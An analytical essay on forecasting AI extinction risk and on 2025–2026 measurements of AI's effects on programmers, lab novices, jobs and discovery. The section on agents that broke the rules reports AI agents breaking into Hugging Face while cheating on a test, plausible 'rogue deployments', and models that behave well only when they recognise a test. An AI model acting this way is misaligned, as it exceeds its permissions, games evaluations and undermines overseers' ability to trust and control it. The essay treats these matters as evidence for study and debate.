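Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have almost no basis, and that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a reason they can examine. They don't claim that giving a one-off event a probability is meaningless. But they point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everybody would ask for the evidence. A tipster who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because nobody has to take the bet. If a government banned companies from releasing AI models openly,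 however, people who reasonably reject the forecast would have to live with the consequences.

### Cases, theory and judgement

A forecaster can try to justify a probability with past cases, with a theory, or with judgement. Insurers use past cases, estimating a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by a fifth, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate this way. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, argued that one could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations or forced currency conversions.

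Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is far from any precedent. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. None of these helps much in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is the source of most of the uncertainty.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases. They can extend that relation to impacts larger than any on record. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to work out the energy needed to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The risk is the expected frequency of impacts above that energy.

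AI forecasters have no comparable relation to extend. The closest equivalents are forecasts that compare AI's computing power with the brain's, but their assumptions are much shakier than the astronomers'. Even if those assumptions were right, the forecasts would only suggest when AI might match us, not whether we would lose control of it.

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal uses terrorism to show that a large number of cases doesn't help much without understanding the physics. Researchers catalogued over 13,000 attacks across 50 years and found that the number of deaths follows a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. He advises readers not to take this estimate seriously. The recorded attacks differ in size by a factor of about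 a thousand, while the extension covers another factor of ten million. A slight bend in the curve could make the estimate a thousand times smaller, and new weapons could make it much larger.

The risk from an asteroid is also a little harder to estimate than it looks, because humanity might deflect the asteroid, and nobody can estimate the chance of that from past impacts. But astronomers can still calculate what would happen if nobody intervened. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that AI has no such baseline, since it exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable as part of making it useful. Every p(doom) therefore includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent the catastrophe. One forecaster might say 1% because the danger seems small, and another because governments seem likely to deal with it. If a government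 took the second forecast as a reason to do nothing, that forecast would no longer apply.

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor say that judgement must itself rest on cases or theory, and merely excuses the forecaster from explaining the estimate. That seems slightly too strong. Someone who combines several weak analogies and a partial theory may know more than someone who has considered none of them. But if judgement is informative here, the estimates of careful people who share their reasons should move somewhat closer together.

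### What the 2022 tournament found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this from June to October 2022. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers.) Participants wrote out the reasons for their long-range estimates and tried to persuade each other.

The organisers couldn't pay people for being right about extinction, so they offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' forecasts (reciprocal scoring). Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned a few months earlier, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), that tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-range questions that can stand in for the long-range ones are hard to find.

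The participants gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians for AI experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of eight, but the spread within each group is larger. An AI expert at the 75th percentile gave a figure at least a hundred times higher than a superforecaster at the 25th. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster, only speculation that anyone might offer. One suggestion was that an AI might accidentally kill us by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

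The composition of the groups must have affected the medians. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They added that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that treats extinction as one of the world's most important problems. A different set of AI experts might well have given a lower median.

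The incentives may also have distorted the answers. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander discusses the worry that superforecasters, who are used to being paid for correct answers, will underrate an event after which nobody gets paid. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's answers, was partly a way around this. But the medians are now public, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect participants in any future tournament to start from them, since they are the obvious guess at what everyone else will say. The estimates could then converge without anyone having learned anything about AI.

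Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants who disagreed in 2022 had not materially changed each other's views after four months of discussion. They think this would be puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but not if people look for support for what they already believe when events can't prove them wrong for a long time. In support of this explanation, the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

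Fatigue probably doesn't explain why the two sides stayed so far apart. The format may have been tiring, and one participant recalls waiting over a week for feedback and by then having forgotten the argument. But the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the exercise in spring 2023 under better conditions and got nearly the same result. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls between eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding didn't cause the disagreement.

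The sceptics and the concerned group largely agreed about what AI would be able to do. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about what would follow, and the concerned group's probability of catastrophe was about 200 times higher. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, while the sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. Both are plausible reference classes, and the split is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people choose the class by intuition.

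Asking participants to find evidence that would settle the dispute helped very little. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides' estimates, on average. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to the risk after GPT-4 came out. Their p(doom) therefore included a guess about how much other people would do to reduce the risk.

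The format of the question can matter more than the choice of reference class. In a survey of college graduates that titotal discusses, the median chance of extinction by AI was 2% when people answered in percentages. When the researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for an answer of the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller. The two can't both be reasonable estimates of the same risk. An employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less suggestible. That is plausible, but a small fraction of the effect would cover the gap between those two groups' medians.

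### Can a track record settle it?

When people's reasons don't decide a question, we often trust whoever has been right before. Forecasting platforms measure this with scoring rules. If a forecaster gives an event a probability q, the logarithmic score is

ln q if the event happens, and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't.

The score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. The Brier score is

(q − o)²,

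where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Under both rules forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe.

The logarithmic and Brier scores both barely penalise people for exaggerating a tiny risk. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen. Under the logarithmic score, the first person loses 0.01 and the second loses almost nothing. When someone gives a 70% chance on an ordinary question, the outcome changes their score by about 0.85, over eighty times as much. Under the Brier score, the corresponding figures are 0.0001 and 0.4. A little luck on ordinary questions can therefore hide a huge error about rare events.

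Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. To have a 95% chance that F gets the better score, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

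G's floor is ε, here 0.01. The floor matters only for a fraction ε of events, and on those events F's average advantage is proportional to ε under the logarithmic score and to ε² under the Brier score. Over all events, the advantage is therefore proportional to ε² or ε³. Random error in the average score over N forecasts shrinks as 1/√N, so detecting the advantage takes roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic score or 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. With ε at 0.01, these are 10⁸ and 10¹² forecasts.

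The numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, and each has their own luck. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical whenever the true probability was 1% or more, and most of the luck would cancel. A rough calculation then gives about 100,000 questions under either score, of which only the thousand or so about rare events would matter. A test could also ask only about rare events. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated one-in-a-million events expects about five to happen and will almost certainly see none. This kind of exaggeration can therefore be detected in principle, and Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling it "simply empirically undetectable". But it is undetectable in the records that forecasters actually have, since even the whole 2022 tournament had only 172 questions.

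Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage forecasters to give higher probabilities. Under the logarithmic score, anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so they argue that an unsure forecaster should choose the high end of their range. This isn't much of a distortion, though. Suppose you think a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. You get the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is also the probability you should use to calculate expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that reporting the average gives the best expected score, although they think the median may be closer to what people mean by their true belief.

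The hardest objection to answer is that forecasters' skill may not carry over to extinction by AI. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe them, because nothing suggests that skill at predicting elections helps with predicting aliens. Extinction by AI may be just as remote from the questions on which forecasters have built their records. The near-zero correlations that the Forecasting Research Institute found in the tournament are consistent with this.

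### Are the numbers still worth stating?

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people make claims about the future with or without numbers, and that numbers make it easier to hold them to those claims. She has a stake in this, as she worked for Metaculus when she wrote it and had earlier helped to study the tournament. But she is right that words are a poor substitute for numbers. When an intelligence researcher asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to common phrases about likelihood, their answers varied widely.

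Narayanan and Kapoor themselves needed a number to say what they would count as a low risk. To show that numbers mislead people, they tell the story of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who had described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They add that 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimism, which puts the limit at about 0.015%. Nothing else in their essay states the limit as clearly.

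Numbers also let other people check whether someone's views are consistent. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the existential risk to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. Hickman doesn't mention this contradiction, but it supports her case, because nobody would have noticed it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

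Hickman's best example of accountability is the war in Ukraine. On 15 December 2021 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade before 2023, and by 11 February they had raised it to 70%. On 9 February Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February, and anyone could then see who had done better. Forecasts of AI extinction will never be settled in public like this. Hickman suggests tracking who is consistently wrong about AI in the short run, which helps show whom to trust about AI's progress but, on the tournament's evidence so far, not about catastrophe.

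Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also cuts both ways, as several of their readers noticed. They conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and is even likely to increase existential risk. But if nobody can estimate the risk, how do they know that? A claim that some policy would raise the chance of extinction is itself a forecast about an event with no reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend it in a later essay. In this one they say only that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom, and for that reason they leave out the ways in which forecasters might underestimate the risk. The burden of proof may be a good political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. (Whether governments should act without a trustworthy probability is a further question.)

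We can use a figure like 3% or 0.38% to learn what a forecaster thinks and to find contradictions in those views, but it can't be as authoritative as an insurer's or an astronomer's estimate. The same is true of a claim that the risk is "negligible".

### Evidence for, evidence against, and ignorance

Some of this trouble comes from combining two kinds of uncertainty in one number. Lohn (2026) separates randomness from ignorance in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. When you roll a normal die, you don't know which face will come up, but with an unfamiliar die you may not know what is on the faces either. He thinks AI risk is mostly like the unfamiliar die.

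Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Will it land on a star?

- You know of one star among six sides, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.
- Only two sides definitely have no star, so up to 4/6 of the die could have one. Lohn calls this Plausibility.

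He therefore asks for three numbers that add up to one: C for the evidence that the event will happen, N for the evidence that it won't, and I for ignorance. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and he calculates the probability as C / (C + N). The table shows these values for the die and for two possible meanings of a 25% chance of catastrophe from AI, the concerned group's starting figure in 2023.

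| Case | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| AI catastrophe, no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| AI catastrophe, almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

An expert in the middle row knows everything relevant and thinks catastrophe is less likely than not. An expert in the bottom row has hardly any evidence either way and can't rule catastrophe out. Both would tell a reporter "25%", but a minister would have good reason to respond to them differently, perhaps by funding research in the second case.

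The scheme can also show where people disagree. Lohn points out that a sceptic with the numbers 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5 gets a probability of 0.1%, while a worried expert with 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998 gets 25%. They agree exactly about the evidence for catastrophe, so they should argue about the evidence against it. Lohn doubts that the real groups were like this, since each had its own favourite argument, but nobody asked them the questions needed to find out.

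Combining several experts' estimates is harder. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and their evidence is independent, the result depends on what each means by the remaining percentage. If it represents ignorance, the experts don't conflict, and the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, with a Plausibility of 100%. If it represents evidence against catastrophe, their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, their agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.29 is contradiction. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%.

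The same two statements can therefore support a Belief from 3% to 32%, depending on the rule. This partly supports Lohn's argument, because it shows how much we fail to learn when an expert says only "15%". But it also gives an analyst who wants an alarming or soothing answer some room to choose a rule that produces it. Lohn admits that the methods can give strange results and that none is always best.

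A bigger problem is that the three numbers are guesses. You can count the unseen sides of a die because you know it has six, but nobody can count the unseen possibilities for AI extinction. An expert who claims to be 99.6% ignorant is therefore guessing just as much as one who puts the probability at 25%. This is hard to see in the final probability because the formula leaves out I. In the bottom row of the table, splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give 50% instead of 25%, and nobody could tell from the evidence which was right. Lohn concedes that his numbers, like probabilities, are attempts "to quantify the unknowable", and says that his main aim is clearer communication.

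Almost anything we know very little about has high Plausibility, including some alien invasion scenarios, so a government can't respond to Plausibility alone. It also needs to know what evidence supports the Belief. Lohn advises continuing to ask experts for a probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would be useful even without numbers. Evan Hubinger didn't answer either question when he gave his estimate of "more than 10%".

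## What has been measured about AI's effects?

People who reject estimates of the probability of catastrophe often ask for measurements of what AI is doing now, and many exist. Researchers have run randomised trials, followed programmers through company records, counted young workers on payrolls and tracked discoveries in several fields. These studies test some assumptions that forecasters and sceptics rely on, such as that AI speeds up skilled work or that bottlenecks keep its effects small, but they don't directly test forecasts of AGI.

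### Programmers who thought they were faster

Many claims that AI speeds people up are self-reported. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in a randomised trial for METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models of early 2025.

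The trial measured

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative S means that AI saves time. Beforehand the programmers expected −24%, and afterwards they believed that it had been −20%. The measured value was +19%, so they were slower with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning did even worse than the programmers, predicting −39% and −38%.

The programmers' predicted times correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they got the direction of AI's effect wrong. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

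This is good evidence that self-reports can mislead, even when they come from skilled people who have just spent weeks using the tool. That is a problem for any forecast that relies on such reports, including one of the methods behind the AI Futures Project's November dates. The trial is weaker evidence about how useful AI is. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% slower, and the setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and the participants already knew them very well. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects.

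### Why the repeat went wrong

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, complains about posts that presented the first figure as proof of an 18% productivity boost, although METR had called its own data unreliable.

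But many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because the coin flip might leave them without AI for those tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight still take ten hours each and the other two take two hours each, so the whole list takes 84 hours instead of 100. If she holds back those two, the trial will show no time saved.

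METR also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more of the people keenest to use AI. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the measured one, and that AI helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before. This is plausible, but it rests partly on conversations with participants, the kind of evidence the first trial discredited. The refusals are somewhat better evidence, because people gave up paid work to avoid working without AI, but they may have preferred AI because it made the work less tiring.

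The first trial's result has also dated quickly. One participant wrote, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, that the models had improved so much since February 2025 that he could believe AI had slowed him down then, but found it much harder to believe by the time the results came out. Developers have replaced those models several times since. The study was careful, but hardly anybody still uses the tools it tested, so in late 2026 its 19% figure isn't good evidence about current AI.

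### Novices in a laboratory

One of the most serious warnings about AI is that it will help amateurs make biological weapons. Models do very well on written tests of laboratory biology, sometimes better than experts, but these tests don't measure practical skills such as keeping cells alive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks in summer 2025 on tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the internet but no AI, and the other half had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

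In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group. Nine successes are too few to rule out a benefit from AI, as the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more of the AI group than the internet group reached 21 of them. For an average novice using mid-2025 models, a very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to a doubling of the chance of success.

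Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both figures were far too high, mainly because the forecasters underestimated how hard the laboratory work is. They may not have overrated the benefit of AI, since their predictions imply that it makes success 2.25 times as likely, and the trial's results don't rule out that ratio.

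Participants who had AI came to think that it helped them less, while those who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source. Unlike METR's programmers, the people using AI in the laboratory lost some of their optimism, perhaps because a dead cell culture is easier to notice than lost time.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case. Safety researchers worry about the rare person who is unusually able and determined, and an average over undergraduates with four hours of AI training doesn't measure what that person could do. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture to the model. Newer models also make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, such as wrong DNA sequences, so this result too may be out of date.

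### Twice as much code, but not twice as much software

Field studies follow people in their ordinary jobs. They can cover far more people than a trial and include newer tools, but researchers don't randomly assign who uses AI, so they have to estimate what would have happened without it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are bundles of code changes submitted for review. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests in January–April 2025, just before the order, to 44.3 in April 2026.

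Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues got their main estimate of 1.46 times by comparing each developer's output with the same person's earlier output, and with the same month's output from colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with people who hadn't started using it yet, gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice, but the estimate depends heavily on the comparison used.

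The typical pull request nearly doubled in length, so people don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, as a target like this encourages them to do. Code review came under strain, with each reviewer handling about twice as many pull requests. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while AI reviewed 84% by the end. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise. The researchers acknowledge that none of their checks measures the value of the extra code. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, since it put no limit on what staff could spend on AI.

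Other data are less reassuring about quality. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites records from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than those gains.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked what happened to the extra code. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows output after developers had adopted autocomplete, an interactive agent and an agent that works alone, as a multiple of output without these tools.

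| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The further down the table, the closer the measure is to something that a customer can use, and the smaller the gain. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which every stage needs both the output of the stage before and some human effort, and the two are poor substitutes. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. In a simple version with equal weights, output is

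Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the code that AI helps to write and H is the human effort in the next stage. Both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. If A becomes infinite, output still rises to only 1.26.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that bottlenecks hold back AI's effects, but the limit of 1.26 applies only while H stays fixed, and the company that He and colleagues studied had already handed much of its reviewing to AI. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion expect AI to take over the later stages too. If it does, gains at the bottom of the table could catch up with those at the top, but they won't if some stage still needs people.

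Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. Developers released more new apps in most of them, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which. The data also don't cover software that companies write for internal use, where AI may be more valuable.

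More activity therefore doesn't necessarily mean more output. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Figures like this, including those AI companies report about themselves, show that programmers use AI a great deal, but they don't measure how much anyone benefits.

### Are young workers losing out?

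If AI lets experienced staff produce more, employers may hire fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this effect in monthly payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million US workers. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% across their sample and by 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

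Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no such gap. Most of the gap among young workers comes from employers hiring fewer of them, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with tasks.

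Earlier versions of the study had headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but they used a different calculation that adjusted for what was happening at each firm. Comparing those figures with the new 19% exaggerates the change. On the new measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points in about a year.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they adjust for the education an occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data.

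The most developed rival explanation is remote work. Jobs done on a laptop are easy to do from home, and they are also the ones a language model can most easily help with. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they put both explanations into one statistical model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI was much smaller and often indistinguishable from zero. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the timing supports them, because the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. The economist Joshua Mask found a similar pattern in pay. New workers earn less in occupations suited to remote work, while those in AI-exposed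 occupations show no consistent harm (Temple University, 2026).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also controlled for remote work and still found the gap. When two explanations apply to nearly the same jobs, modest differences in data or method can determine which one the results support. More recent data should help distinguish them. A remote-work explanation has to account for why the gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after the pandemic, and an AI explanation has to account for what began in early 2022.

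Other critics doubt the AI explanation on different grounds. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call it flawed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without a degree, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. This shows that something besides AI is hurting young workers, but AI could still be adding to the harm. The economist Anders Humlum cites a study of more than 21,000 US firms in which those that invested most in AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% over the two years after adopting it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI simply replaces entry-level workers. However, a growing firm is likely to spend more on both software and staff, so the figure doesn't show that AI creates entry-level jobs.

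These statistics show that AI had not caused mass unemployment by mid-2026, but they can't show whether forecasts about 2030 are right. The researchers who study these statistics don't treat them as reassurance. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes economists who disagree about how AI is affecting jobs now but agree that a major shift in employment is under way.

### Has AI sped up discovery?

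Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on AI making discoveries, especially about how to build better AI. Individual discoveries made with AI don't show whether the overall pace has changed, because people might have made them without AI at about the same time. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush compared public counts of discoveries in 2026 with those from earlier years. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

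The clearest acceleration is in finding security flaws in software.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) dates a sharp rise in reports of serious software flaws to around late March, when Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model. It is less clear how much AI contributed to the rise. METR could confirm that AI found 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's flaws show any sign of AI involvement. Some people who find flaws may not mention using AI, and others may be searching harder because they fear what attackers will do with it.

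In the first half of 2026, the number of security flaws disclosed rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by 10%. Attacks could be lagging behind disclosures, because attackers often take months or years to use a flaw, or defenders could be fixing the flaws in time.

METR thinks AI has probably accelerated mathematics somewhat, but finds the effect hard to measure. The number of combinatorics papers on the main preprint server roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, though this too may reflect more activity rather than more output. On well-known lists of open problems, METR counts three that mathematicians solved with AI in 2026, one of them only in part, and calls this weak evidence. The survey dates from August and may be out of date. It lists only one Millennium Prize problem as solved, so its count leaves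 out the proofs that AI companies announced in the autumn.

METR found no clear acceleration in algorithmic progress across seven long-running series, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, methods for multiplying matrices, and a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI had contributed to two of the seven without visibly changing the pace. METR finds this puzzling because researchers had reported AI breaking several optimisation records cheaply.

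This result is more relevant to an intelligence explosion than the security result, and it counts somewhat against the forecasters. But the contests are small, and people have spent far more on using AI to look for security flaws. AI companies also have good reason to keep their best algorithms secret, so the public record could look flat even if progress inside a company were speeding up.

### Agents that broke the rules

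For a long time, warnings that AI might act against its developers' wishes rested on theory and on tests in artificial settings. In 2026 AI agents took unauthorised actions on real systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

Earlier in the year, before the break-in, METR had examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. After the break-in, Alexander Barry of Epoch AI argued that it shouldn't have been much of a surprise, because several evaluations had already shown models finding and exploiting flaws in realistic systems. METR's "plausibly" is too vague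 to score as a forecast, and the break-in wasn't quite what METR had described, but its judgement was much closer to what happened than the view that such behaviour is science fiction.

The incidents support instrumental convergence, since the goal in the Hugging Face incident was only a better test score. They also show that current agents can do damage outside the computer systems meant to contain them.

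These incidents don't test the later steps of the argument for extinction. A model that breaks a rule to finish one task may have no goals that last beyond it. Nobody has yet seen an AI gather power over months, hide a plan from people who were looking for it, or hold out against a determined effort to shut it down. Someone who thinks AI safety is an ordinary engineering problem would expect failures like these while the engineering is immature, and so would someone who expects humans to lose control of AI altogether. The incidents therefore barely help to decide between these views, although they are evidence against the view that no such problem existed.

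Safety tests are becoming a less reliable way to study this behaviour. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor reported in a November note for METR that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of their conduct from tests of their abilities, often because the test environment looks fake. A model that recognises a conduct test may behave well only while the test lasts. Real incidents don't have this weakness, but a handful of them can't show how common the behaviour is without a count of how many times agents had the same opportunity and did not take it.

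## What can outsiders check when the evidence lies inside the companies?

The shortest timelines assume that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR's survey of public algorithms found no clear sign of this, but the most relevant evidence is inside the companies. Outsiders have two detailed accounts of that evidence from autumn 2026. METR studied Anthropic's private data for eleven weeks. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed much of what METR had learned. OpenAI published a lot of data about itself, but the company chose and measured all of it.

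### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

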